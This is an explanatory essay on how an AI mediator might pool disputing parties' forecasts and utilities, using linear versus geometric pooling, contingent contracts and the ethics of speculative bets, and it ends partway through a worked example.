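Gilboa and colleagues prove that a rule about agreed probabilities also restricts the AI's disputed ones a good deal. An AI follows the rule exactly when its forecast is a linear combination of the parties' forecasts, with weights that add up to 1, and its utility function is a linear combination of theirs. The argument for the forecast has three steps.

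1. Take an event that every party gives a 50% chance. Compare an act that brings about *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't with an act that does the reverse. Every party is indifferent between the two acts, so the AI must be as well. If it prefers *x* to *y*, it can be indifferent only by giving the event 50% itself.
2. Suppose Carol gives both rain and a train strike an 80% chance, and Dan gives both 20%. The AI must then give rain and a strike the same probability. To see why, suppose it gave rain 60% and a strike 50%. Toss a fair coin, and consider the event that it lands heads and it rains, or lands tails and there is no strike. Carol gives this event 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and so does Dan. The AI gives it 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%, which contradicts step 1.
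3. The AI's probability for an event therefore depends only on the parties' probabilities for it. Using a coin to choose between two events averages each party's probabilities for them, and it averages the AI's too. Only a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities behaves this way for every pair of events.

Once the parties agree on the odds, they are in the situation that Harsanyi studied, so his theorem supplies the weighted sum of utilities.

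No real system will follow such a rule perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) therefore examines when a decision-maker's forecast is approximately a linear combination of the parties' forecasts.

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues doesn't determine the weights. It even allows a negative weight, which moves the AI's forecast away from a party's, or a weight of 1 on a single party, though extra conditions can exclude both. Brandl derives a specific rule for groups of three or more. Among other things, he requires the AI to treat all parties alike, and not to change its ranking of two acts just because someone's view of an unrelated act has changed. The AI must then give every party's forecast equal weight, put each party's utilities on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and add them up.

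The same formula can be applied to the jersey dispute, which has only two parties. Each side scored its best ruling at 100, its worst at 0 and the half refund at 60. The two sides' scores add up to 100 whichever side wins before the referee, and to 120 for the half refund. The AI therefore ranks the half refund first whatever forecast it uses, although both sides prefer the referee.

Putting everyone on the same scale stops a party from gaining influence by claiming that everything matters enormously to it. It also hides differences in what is at stake. If losing would mildly annoy the buyer but put the seller out of business, the formula still counts the gap between best and worst as 1 for each. An overseer who thinks one party has much more to lose needs different weights, and has to defend them on ethical grounds.

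### Two ways to pool forecasts

Combining several forecasts into one by a formula is called *pooling*. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) sets out the two best-known formulas. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities the parties give to each state. *Geometric pooling* raises each party's probability for a state to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results. With two equally weighted parties, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. The resulting numbers usually don't add up to 1 across the states, so the last step is to rescale them.

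*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) compares the formulas on a variant of the duel with three states, in which either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The second man wins in the last two states. As before, the first man values winning at 1 and dying at −5. The second man also values winning at 1, but he is so reckless that he values dying and not fighting equally, at 0. If the AI averages their utilities, a win for the first man is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2.

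| Forecast | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has better weapon | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 to him |
| Second man's | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 to him |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 to the AI |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 12% | 37% | −0.74 to the AI |

Under either pool, the AI would call off the duel that both men want. The two pools give nearly the same forecast until everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. Each man then drops the better-weapon state and rescales his other probabilities, so the first man puts his own chance of winning at 94% and the second puts the first man's chance at 50%.

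| Method | Chance that the first man would win | Value of the duel to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, pooling the men's new forecasts | 72% | −0.19 |
| Linear, updating the old pool | 83% | 0.08 |
| Geometric, by either route | 80.5% | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, the AI's decision depends on when it pools the men's forecasts. If it pools them before the news arrives and then updates the result, it favours the duel. If it waits for the news and then pools the men's updated forecasts, it opposes the duel, even though it has the same information.

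An AI with this inconsistency can lose money to anyone who notices it. Before the news, it would pay about $83 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first man would win and is refunded if the second man has the better weapon. If it then learns that the second man doesn't have the better weapon, and pools the men's new forecasts, it would sell the ticket back for about $72. It loses about $11 in that case and nothing otherwise. The other trader can make the AI lose whatever happens by adding a side bet on the weapon at odds the AI considers fair.

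Geometric pooling avoids this because it combines forecasts by multiplying probabilities, and Bayes' rule also updates by multiplying. To update on evidence, each party multiplies its probability for every state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then rescales. Suppose the parties give a state probabilities *p* and *q* and agree on that likelihood, *L*. Pooling their updated forecasts then gives, before rescaling, √(*pL* × *qL*) = *L* × √(*pq*), which is also the result of pooling first and updating afterwards.

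Linear pooling can also be made consistent, but only if the weights shift towards whoever predicted the evidence better. The first man had given the news that there was no better weapon a 90% chance, and the second had given it 30%. Multiplying their equal weights by these figures and rescaling gives weights of 75% and 25%. The linear pool is then 83%. The AI would have to remember the original forecasts to do this. Dietrich points out that no linear formula based only on the parties' current forecasts and values will work, even with variable weights, unless it gives one party's forecast all the weight.

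He has a second objection to the rule of Gilboa and colleagues. Suppose that before the Brexit referendum, everyone in a group was sure that leaving the EU would harm the British economy. Some thought that government advisers had predicted harm, and trusted them. Others thought that the advisers had predicted no harm, and thought they were wrong. The members agree on the probability of harm only because they disagree about both what the advisers predicted and whether they were right, yet the rule would count this as real agreement. The rule fails for a similar reason under complementary ignorance, as the losing bet on horses 1 and 2 showed.

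Dietrich therefore requires the AI to respect unanimity only when the parties have the same forecast for every state. He also requires that the AI update by Bayes' rule and that small changes in the parties' preferences have only small effects on the AI's. The only rules that meet all three requirements combine utilities linearly and forecasts geometrically. The theorem needs at least three uncertain states. With two, any news that rules one out makes everyone certain of the other, so the formulas can't give different results.

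Even with two states and news that only shifts the odds, averaging the forecasts before the news can give a different result from averaging them afterward. Suppose the buyer and the seller put the chance of a full refund at 90% and 10%, and then see a photograph that both consider twice as likely if a refund is coming. Their forecasts rise to about 95% and 18%, which average 56%. If the AI had averaged their forecasts first, it would have started at 50% and moved to 67%. Geometric pooling gives 67% in either order.

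### What geometric pooling costs

A geometric pool depends on how finely the AI divides the possibilities. Suppose the buyer and the seller now both give a full refund a 50% chance. If the AI lists only "refund" and "no refund", both formulas give 50%. But the AI might split "no refund" into two states, one where the referee refuses because the jersey matched the listing and one where the referee refuses because the buyer complained too late.

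| | Refund | No refund: jersey matched | No refund: complaint too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Seller | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric pool | 78% | 11% | 11% |

The geometric pool now gives a refund a 78% chance, although both parties still say 50%. This may be an excellent inference or a serious mistake, depending on the evidence behind the 1% figures. If the buyer has a photograph showing that the jersey didn't match, and the seller has a record showing that the complaint arrived in time, then together they have nearly eliminated both grounds for refusal, and a refund is more likely than either of them thinks. But if the 1% figures are only hunches, the AI has no good reason to be more confident than the parties are.

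The same thing happens in a purer form in that race, where Carol had ruled out horse 1 and Dan horse 2. A linear pool gives horse 3 a 50% chance of winning, while a geometric pool correctly gives it 100%. However, a geometric pool also gives each party a veto, because anyone who assigns a state zero probability sets its combined probability to zero, however little evidence they have. If one party is certain of one state and another is certain of a different one, every state gets zero and the formula produces no forecast.

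Dietrich accepts that linear pooling is less sensitive to how the states are divided, but doubts that this advantage holds in practice. When people see a longer list of possibilities, they become aware of things they hadn't considered and revise their probabilities for the old ones, so linear pooling would give a different answer too. This is a fair point about people, but it matters less for a mediator that writes the list itself. With geometric pooling, such a mediator could move the forecast by 28 points just by splitting one state into two, without asking anybody anything new.

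### Choosing the forecast and the weights separately

Pivato and Tchouante question whether one theorem should settle both how much each party's interests count and how to combine the parties' forecasts. The first is an ethical question. The second is a question about evidence, and the best method depends on where the forecasts came from. Pivato and Tchouante therefore look for a unanimity rule that determines how to combine utilities but leaves open how to combine forecasts.

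Their rule applies to events whose odds hardly anyone can dispute. Carol may expect a warm day tomorrow and Dan a cold one, but if a very precise instrument measures the temperature at noon, both should give about a 10% chance that the sixth decimal digit is a 7. Their probabilities get closer with each further decimal place. Henri Poincaré used similar reasoning to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing how hard the croupier will spin it. Private information rarely disturbs this agreement. Even a good weather report hardly changes anyone's odds for the sixth decimal digit.

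When people agree about bets on events like these, their agreement must come from what they want. Pivato and Tchouante show that an AI that respects such agreements must use a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but this theorem does not restrict the AI's forecast. A separate theorem covers choices between acts with the same two possible outcomes, where everyone prefers the same outcome. If the AI must also respect unanimity about these choices, and each party has a single forecast, the AI's forecast must be a weighted average of theirs. A designer can leave out this second requirement, which makes sense when the parties may have different private information, because the bets on the three horses are choices of this kind.

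In Dietrich's duel, with the averaged utilities of 0.5 and −2, this approach would give the duel a positive expected utility only if the first man's chance of winning is above 80%. Linear pooling after the news gives 72%, updating the old pool gives 83%, and geometric pooling gives 80.5%. Only the first figure is below the threshold, so the verdict depends on the choice of formula. The AI would do better to stop and investigate. It could ask why the second man puts their strength at even odds, or find someone who has seen both men shoot.

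That advice seems the most useful for an AI that serves real parties. If every reasonable way of combining the forecasts gives the same ranking, as all of them did before the news about the weapon, the AI doesn't need to choose among them. If the rankings differ, the overseer should know that the verdict depends on which formula the AI used.

### The AI's own forecast

An AI may also have information about the future that the parties lack. Mongin's argument from reasons assumes an observer who contributes nothing of her own, but a mediator with good records of how referees rule can make its own forecast. That forecast could give it an independent reason for or against a deal that the parties want for conflicting reasons.

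A linear pool with positive weights stays within the range of the parties' forecasts, so it can't correct an error they share. Two founders who both overrate their company will produce a pool that overrates it too. An AI that knows how often similar companies fail could go outside the range. It is also likely to have an advantage when the parties' hopes bias their forecasts, as with the buyer and the seller, and when similar cases are common enough to learn from. It can add less when the question has no close precedents or when the parties have seen evidence that the AI hasn't.

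An overseer can test this advantage by scoring forecasts on past cases with the quadratic rule, under which lower scores are better. The AI needs to beat the average of the parties' forecasts, not just each party's own, because averaging the forecasts never gives a worse score than the average of the parties' scores. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of a refund at 90% and the seller puts it at 10%. Whichever way the referee rules, one of them scores 0.01 and the other 0.81, an average of 0.41. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. If the AI says 70%, and refunds follow in 70% of such cases, its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only slightly better than 0.25. An overseer would need a good number of settled cases to be sure of the difference, and they should be cases of the same sort, since a model that predicts elections well may predict referees' rulings poorly.

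The AI doesn't have to choose between its own forecast and the parties'. It can start with its own and treat what they say as evidence. Suppose that in past disputes, referees granted a refund 60% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 2 in favour. Suppose also that buyers who went on to win were twice as likely to claim a 90% chance as buyers who went on to lose. The buyer's claim then doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If sellers facing defeat were only half as likely to sound as confident as this seller does, his claim halves the odds again. The AI is back at 60%, where a simple average of the parties' forecasts would have left it at 50%. (This calculation assumes that, given the result, one side's confidence reveals nothing about the other's.)

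If buyers always claim 90% whatever the merits of their case, the claim should not change the mediator's forecast, but a pooling formula would still let it raise the forecast. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, call updating on other people's forecasts the "supra-Bayesian ideal". They identify conditions, which they describe as restrictive, under which it gives the same answer as geometric pooling. For a mediator with a long record of similar disputes, this kind of updating is probably better than any pooling formula. A mediator without such a record would have to invent the likelihoods, and a simple pool is then easier to explain and check.

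### When the parties follow the AI

An AI that announces a forecast may change the forecasts it is trying to combine. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback in a mathematical model of a population. Everyone starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly revises their belief towards a weighted average of what others believe. An AI publishes its own weighted average of people's beliefs, and people move part of the way towards that as well. The AI then learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Acemoglu and colleagues judge the result by how far people's eventual shared belief is from the plain average of the original information.

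Their equations apply to the buyer and the seller. Suppose that without an AI, each gives 80% of the weight to their own view and 20% to the other's in every round. They would gradually converge on 50%. Now suppose there is also an AI that gives the buyer's view three-quarters of the weight, perhaps because she writes longer messages. From the second round on, each party gives half the weight to the AI's last forecast, and the AI gives half the weight to its own last forecast and half to the parties' latest views.

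| Round | Buyer | Seller | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | None yet |
| 1 | 74% | 26% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| 3 | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Long run | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The shared forecast is 14 points higher than it would have been without the AI, even though no new evidence has appeared. To an observer, this would look like a successful exchange of views. At 50%, both parties would have preferred the half refund, which each values at 60, and they could have settled. At 64%, the buyer still wants the referee while the seller wants the half refund, so the AI has helped to create a dispute.

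Choosing better weights is an unreliable fix if the AI updates its forecast too quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues show that practically no choice of weights then improves learning across the whole range of social networks and patterns of AI use they consider, though some do if the AI updates slowly enough. Giving extra weight to a minority's views can also backfire in a segregated population, because the feedback amplifies that correction too. AIs that each learn from people who know about a particular topic improve learning in all the environments studied. Replacing them with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

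The model assumes that people move towards the AI's forecast and doesn't measure how far they do. It also describes long-run beliefs in a population, so its results carry over to a single dispute only by analogy. Still, the studies described earlier found that chatbot conversations shifted people's priorities and their views on public questions, so such conversations probably affect people's probability estimates too.

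The main danger for an AI mediator is that its own forecast could make a bad agreement pass every test. If both parties adopt the AI's forecast, any deal they then accept will pass the common-forecast and all-forecasts tests, because their forecasts no longer conflict. The belief-neutral test will also use only that forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the parties will agree for the same mistaken reason instead of for conflicting ones. A single model that mediates thousands of disputes could repeat the mistake in all of them.

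A mediator can limit this risk by collecting the parties' forecasts before it reveals its own, and by keeping those first answers for any later test. When it shares its forecast, it should show the past cases behind it, such as how many similar complaints led to refunds, so that the parties can challenge the comparison. An overseer should continue to score the parties' first forecasts alongside the AI's. If people consult the same model before they arrive, their first forecasts will move closer to the AI's, and their agreement with it will no longer be independent evidence that it is right.

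## Whether informed consent is enough

Two people may still want the deal after a mediator has taken every precaution described so far. The buyer and the seller in the jersey dispute have exchanged evidence and heard each other's forecasts. The mediator has shown them that no shared forecast would make both prefer the referee to the half refund. Each replies that the other is wrong, and they ask for the referee anyway.

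The tests support the claim that the parties' agreement gives the mediator no independent reason to think the referee is a good idea, but not the stronger claim that the parties should not be allowed one. Mongin and Gilboa and colleagues make only the weaker claim, even about the duel.

Mongin's distinction between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty explains the gap between the two claims. When voters unanimously elect a president for tactical reasons, the result is legitimate under democratic sovereignty. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the voters never shared a preference. Mongin grants that conflicting reasons are probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but he doesn't think the problem is serious enough to call that principle into question.

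The buyer and the seller have a similar authority over their own dispute. Their consent allows the mediator to appoint the referee and weakens any complaint the loser might make later. It doesn't show that the referee is a wise choice, just as a patient's consent to surgery doesn't show that the operation will work.

### Contracts that build on disagreement

Negotiation theorists often welcome differing forecasts. In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), David Lax and James Sebenius count them among the differences that negotiators can use to create value. They recommend *contingent contracts*, deals whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out, such as those that tie a chief executive's pay to the share price. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe a contingent agreement as a bet that builds on negotiators' different expectations. They argue that negotiators are most likely to find one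 if they explore their differences thoroughly.

The sale of a small drug company shows what these contracts can achieve. The company is waiting for a regulator to approve its only product. The owner puts the chance of approval at 80% and the buyer at 30%. Neither minds risk, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| | If the regulator approves | If the regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value to the owner | 9 | 3 |
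| Company's value to the buyer | 10 | 4 |
| Contract A: 3.5 now and 6 on approval | Each gains 0.5 | Each gains 0.5 |
| Contract B: 2.5 now and 8 on approval | Owner gains 1.5, buyer loses 0.5 | Owner loses 0.5, buyer gains 1.5 |

The owner expects keeping the company to be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. The buyer expects owning it to be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. No fixed price suits both, although the company is worth 1 more to the buyer than to the owner whatever the regulator decides.

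The parties' disagreement about the regulator was blocking a good deal, and Contract A's contingent payment lets the sale go ahead. Both sides gain whatever the regulator does, so neither has to be right about it, and the contract passes all three tests.

Both sides would nevertheless prefer contract B. The owner expects 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 from it, and the buyer expects 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9. Together they expect to gain 2 from a sale that creates only 1. The contracts differ by a bet in which the buyer pays the owner an extra 1 on approval and the owner gives up 1 on refusal. A negotiator who counts what both sides expect to gain will value contract B at twice contract A, even though half of that value exists only in the parties' forecasts.

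The common-forecast test misses this bet if the mediator compares contract B only with no sale, because at even odds each side would still gain 0.5. The mediator should also compare B with contract A. No shared forecast makes both sides prefer B to A, since the owner prefers B only if the chance of approval is above 50%, and the buyer only if it is below 50%. A mediator drafting a contingent contract can look for the version with the least risk to the parties, then treat any larger stakes as a separate bet.

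Contingent terms also change which outcome the parties want. Under contract B, the buyer controls the company but does better if the regulator refuses, so it has a reason to neglect the application. Under contract A, the buyer has no financial reason to pursue it. Paying 3.7 now and 5.6 on approval would solve this. Both sides would still gain whether or not the regulator approved, and the buyer would gain 0.4 more from approval than from refusal.

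*Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a similar problem in a negotiation between a company and an artist. The company offered her a royalty on each set sold, which suggested it feared poor sales just when it wanted her to commit a lot of time. A royalty might also have given it a reason to market the sets less. They settled on a fixed fee, which put the marketing risk on the company, probably the party better able to bear it. But the artist then had no direct incentive to put in extra work.

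### The case for letting people bet

Contract B and the referee need to be defended on grounds of autonomy, but Contract A doesn't, because nobody loses. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) considers two investors who both know that they want to trade only because their forecasts differ, and that they can't both expect to gain under any one forecast. Their trade harms nobody else. Duffie doesn't see much philosophical justification for stopping them.

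Duffie appeals to the Pareto principle, which Mongin disputes, but the case for leaving the investors alone can be made without it. If people have authority over their own money, they may risk it on a forecast that others think foolish. An overseer needs more reason to overrule them than the fact that one of them must be wrong, since both already accept that.

The overseer may also be wrong about which party is mistaken. Duffie gives the example of an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble when most others disagree. If society could block trades based on forecasts it considered mistaken, it might block this investor's. Such forecasts often cannot be checked against a statistical model. Duffie is more open to restrictions where a gambler has a demonstrable neurological condition, such as an addiction, though he would still weigh their benefits and drawbacks.

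Bets can also reveal information that helps other people. If enough investors bet on a crash, prices will reflect their doubts. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* models markets in which traders naively learn from prices, and finds that prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader. People disagree about how far governments should encourage such activity. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals ranging from subsidies for acquiring information to taxes on transactions.

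This argument works better for public markets than for private settlements. A bet over a jersey produces no price for others to learn from, and the mediator could have learned the parties' forecasts by asking them. If the main reason for a bet is the information it reveals, small stakes may reveal most of that information.

A different argument for permissiveness is that restrictions are hard to apply consistently. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, propose three conditions for a regulator:

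1. Allow any trade that everyone involved wants if they all have the same forecast.
2. After allowing several such trades separately, allow them together if they are unrelated.
3. After allowing two unrelated trades together, allow either of them alone.

They prove that the only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade the parties want.

Their example starts with Ann and Bill's oil bet. Cai has the same forecast as Ann, but will have $2 if oil is expensive and only 10 cents if it is cheap. Djal has the same forecast as Bill and the opposite problem. Cai dislikes risk, so he agrees to give Ann $1 if oil is expensive in return for $1 if it is cheap. Djal and Bill make the reverse trade.

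Each trade involves two people with the same forecast, so the regulator must allow it, and must then allow both together. But all four people end up exactly as they would have if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If the regulator describes the arrangement that way, the third condition requires it to allow Ann and Bill's bet alone.

The common-forecast and all-forecasts tests avoid this conclusion by breaking the second condition. They approve Ann's trade with Cai and Bill's trade with Djal, but reject the two together because no forecast favours both Ann and Bill. Crès and Tvede think this is a mistake, but they acknowledge its appeal with an example. Two people can each take a pink pill or leave it. One choice saves whoever makes it and the other kills them, and the two people disagree about which is which. A regulator who meets both knows that one of them is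 going to die, even though she would have nothing useful to say if she met only one.

Crès and Tvede reply that people act on incompatible beliefs all the time. For example, no single probability that God exists could justify both one person's religious observance and another's lack of it. A state that intervened whenever no shared belief could justify people's choices would become very intrusive.

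This is a good objection to testing people together merely because they live in the same world, but it is less persuasive when they have contracted with each other. In the pill example, neither person gains from the other's death, whereas Ann can win only what Bill loses. A mediator could therefore apply the tests only to parties to the same contract or linked set of contracts. Ann and Bill could still reach the same positions by trading with Cai and Djal, and a mediator that looked at each contract alone would approve. Those trades would at least provide insurance, though Cai and Djal could have insured each other without exposing Ann or Bill to any risk.

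### Whether forecasts deserve the same respect as tastes

All these tests treat a difference in forecasts as more suspect than a difference in tastes. Decision theorists who see probabilities and utilities only as parts of a formula would say that an overseer who accepts someone's taste for apples should also accept Ann's forecast of the oil price. Duffie also takes this view, describing both probability and utility as reflections of personal taste. He adds that watching what people choose is not always enough to tell the two apart.

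In the original oil bet, Ann gives expensive oil a 2/3 chance and values a dollar equally whatever happens. She would make the same choices if she thought the chance was 1/2 but had an oil-heated house, so that a dollar was worth twice as much to her when oil was expensive. Similarly, Bill may give both prices an even chance but value a dollar twice as much when oil is cheap, because he works for an oil company that cuts his pay then.

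On this second account, each expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at even odds. The bet that failed the common-forecast test now passes it as mutual insurance, although the payments and choices are the same.

Even a scoring rule can't distinguish between the two accounts. Under the quadratic rule, the second Ann would do best to report a 2/3 chance of expensive oil, although she believes the chance is 1/2, because a charge hurts her twice as much when oil is expensive. Her report would reflect only her probability combined with her need for money.

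Professional traders pose the same problem. In a model Duffie describes, a trader with an unusual forecast behaves exactly like one who has the usual forecast and is hedging a risk. For example, someone who expects oil to cost $10 more than others expect could place the same orders as someone who shares their forecast but needs to buy 250 barrels. This assumes that the price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20 and that both traders have a constant risk aversion of 0.0001 per dollar. Duffie asks how a regulator could check a trader's claim to be hedging a risk that comes from her own preferences.

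Gilboa and colleagues accept that the formula can be read as a mere summary of choices, but point out that Savage's theorem also allows probabilities to be read as a ranking of events by how likely they are. They imagine someone who may retire to Greenland in twenty years and wants an expert's estimate of how global warming will affect its ice cover. Asking the expert would be easier than studying her choices, and her answer would be valuable because it was not purely subjective. Gayer and colleagues add that utilities still matter after the uncertainty is over, while the old probabilities are out of date or meaningless. Once Ann knows the price of oil, she still cares how much money she has but no longer needs her forecast.

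These replies give good reasons to treat forecasts and tastes differently, but an overseer can't use them to determine which of the two explains a particular trade. Duffie's objection is therefore strongest against a distant regulator who sees only orders and prices. A mediator, however, can ask Ann why she wants the bet. If she mentions her heating bills, it can ask to see one, and Bill can accept her reason without thinking she is wrong about oil.

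### The case for restraint

Lawmakers distinguished insurance from gambling long before decision theorists described spurious unanimity. Under the *insurable interest* rule, people can insure only against events that would harm them. A stranger with no stake in a house, for example, can't insure it against fire. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) traces the rule to an eighteenth-century British statute meant mainly to stop people from using insurance contracts to gamble. The rule still applies under the common law and American states' insurance regulations.

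Posner and Weyl want to extend this idea to finance. A hedge reduces a risk someone already faces, while speculation adds a new one. Until 2000, American exchanges needed approval to trade new derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The regulator applied an "economic purpose" test, which Posner and Weyl consider ill-defined, and loosened its requirements during the 1990s. In 2000, Congress passed a law that kept these products unregulated. Over the next eight years, the volume of privately traded derivatives rose from $95.2 trillion to $592 trillion.

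The agency Posner and Weyl propose would work like the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. In the later published article, they say the main question should be whether people are likely to use a product more often for insurance than for gambling. If the answer is unclear, the agency could consider other effects, such as whether the product helps capital reach good investments. According to CLUCERF, an economic forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, Posner and Weyl would have approved life insurance that a breadwinner buys on their own life, but not a policy on a third party's life.

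Their economic argument is that a bet can harm people who dislike risk even if the money only changes hands. Suppose two people with $10,000 each bet $5,000 on the oil price, and both value money logarithmically. If each believes they have a 2/3 chance of winning, the bet seems as good to each as a certain gain of about $400. With a 1/2 chance, it is as bad for each as a certain loss of about $1,340. The harm comes from exchanging a secure $10,000 for an uncertain amount.

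The legal scholar Lynn Stout also treats trade driven by optimism as a harm in itself, a kind of market failure that predictably causes economic losses to society (Stout 2012). Posner and Weyl report that in 1999 she argued that courts should not enforce speculative financial contracts. That position falls between approval and prohibition, because people could still bet but would have to rely on each other's honesty to collect.

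Blume and colleagues make a case for limiting financial markets when people trade because their forecasts differ. They use a cautious criterion that, as Gilboa and colleagues summarize it, judges an outcome by the welfare of whoever does worst, under the least favourable forecast in a chosen set. Crès and Tvede report that, judged this way, combinations of borrowing limits, transaction taxes and restrictions on what people can trade may do substantially better than unrestricted markets. Someone who gives more weight to the gains of good forecasters could reasonably disagree.

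Restraint also has practical drawbacks. The economist John Cochrane calls the proposed agency a "terrible idea" in The Grumpy Economist's *FDA for Financial Innovation?* (2012). He agrees that some financial products need regulation or even a ban, but thinks Posner and Weyl missed the dangerous ones. He thinks the real question is which institutions should regulate finance, and how.

Duffie doubts that regulators could ban speculation without also blocking useful trades. *Market makers*, for instance, stand ready to buy when investors want to sell quickly. They take on risk for an expected profit, often from a seller who expects the price to fall, so an observer can easily mistake the service for a bet. When Congress prohibited banks from purely speculative trading, it exempted market making and hedging, but Duffie doubts that regulators can reliably distinguish them from speculation.

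### Who bears the loss

The strength of the arguments for consent and for restraint depends on the bet, especially on whether everyone who could lose has agreed to it and whether it uses up something valuable.

| Agreement | Who could lose | Effect on the total | How far consent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | Nobody | Creates $1 million | The deal is worth recommending anyway |
| Oil bet | Ann or Bill | None, if neither minds risk | Far enough to let them bet |
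| Pillow bet | Joe or Bob | Destroys $50 | Far enough, if they know about the $50 |
| Duel | Either man, and anyone who depends on him | Costs a life | It can't speak for the dependants |
| Bet between two pension funds | The funds' members | Loses any fees | The managers' consent isn't enough |

The oil bet is the easiest of these bets to permit. Ann and Bill risk one dollar each, nobody else pays, and the mediator has told them what it knows. The mediator can think the bet is pointless and still accept that the choice is theirs. The pillow bet is more wasteful, but adults may waste their own money. If the mediator left the bettors unaware of the cost, though, it could not rely on their consent, because each would have agreed to a different deal from the one he got.

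The parties' own losses are not always the main concern. When someone insures a stranger's life, the insurer and the policyholder may both consent, but the policyholder now profits if the stranger dies, which endangers the stranger without their consent.

The case for deference is also weak when people bet with somebody else's money. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone arguing that individuals have the same sovereignty over their beliefs as over their tastes, although they don't hold this view, but they can't imagine anyone arguing this for a financial institution. They would be troubled if a pension fund offered members half the market's return and defended this by saying it had adopted an unusually optimistic forecast on their behalf.

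An AI delegate can create the same problem on a smaller scale. A user who tells it to "get a good price" for a bicycle has not agreed to a contract that pays out only if oil becomes expensive. Two delegates with authority to trade could still make a bet that neither user knowingly accepted. Consent should count only if it comes from the person who will bear the loss, and that person knows which prediction the deal depends on. This is an inference from the argument about pension funds, which predates such delegates.

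### Agreement without shared reasons

Mongin's critique can make him seem to overlook the value of agreeing for different reasons. People with different religions and moral views have to live under the same laws, and they could do very little together if they first had to agree on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements that leave deeper questions unsettled *incompletely theorized agreements*. In one of his examples, people support protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some believe humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope obscure species will yield new medicines.

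The philosopher John Rawls describes something similar across a whole society. In an *overlapping consensus*, citizens with different religious and philosophical views support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, citizens would still support the principles if their own group became dominant.

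Both ideas are good replies to the claim that agreement is worthless without shared reasons. They apply well to Mongin's cynics and sentimentalists, who know exactly what the bridge will do and have found a way to settle the matter without either group giving up its values.

They apply less easily to the original bridge, which one group expects to transform the country and the other expects to leave it mostly unchanged. Sunstein's three reasons for protecting a species can all be sound at once, and if the hoped-for medicine never appears, the other two groups lose nothing. In country L, though, the evidence that would satisfy one group would disappoint the other. Keeping quiet about their reasons only postpones the dispute until after the bridge opens.

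Contradictory beliefs alone don't make an agreement fragile. A believer and an atheist can both support religious freedom, although at most one of them is right about God. Each gets the freedom they want whether or not the other is mistaken. By contrast, the two camps that supported a two-thirds voting rule each wanted it because they expected to win the vote, so one was bound to regret its support once the count was known.

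Agreements between rivals often combine a shared benefit with a bet. Two sides in a civil war may accept a ceasefire because each expects to win the election that follows. Suppose each side values peace at 3, winning the election at 2 and losing it at −2. The winner gains 5 from the ceasefire and the loser gains 1, so a mediator can recommend it with confidence even though the two sides' predictions conflict. If each side valued peace at only 1, the loser would be 1 worse off than if the war had continued, and might go back to fighting after the election.

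## Deciding whether to act, redesign the deal or decline

Many agreements, like the ceasefire, combine something useful with a bet. If an AI can separate the two, it can keep the useful part and let the parties decide about the bet on its merits, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole agreement.

An overseer can turn this idea into a procedure with four possible outcomes: act, act after disclosure, redesign the deal, or decline. The procedure is a proposal drawn from the theory, and no published study appears to have tested it on a working system.

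### A building and a bet

Ana and Ben own a plot of land and can either build on it now or wait. Waiting is worth $20,000 to each of them. Their draft contract for building gives Ana $70,000 and costs Ben $20,000 if demand is high, and does the reverse if demand is low. Ana is 80% sure that demand will be high, and Ben is 80% sure that it will be low. Money stands for utility here, so neither minds risk.

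| Option | High demand | Low demand | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 to each | 20 to each | 20 |
| Build on the draft terms | 70 to Ana, −20 to Ben | −20 to Ana, 70 to Ben | 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 20 = 52 |
| Build and split evenly | 25 to each | 25 to each | 25 |

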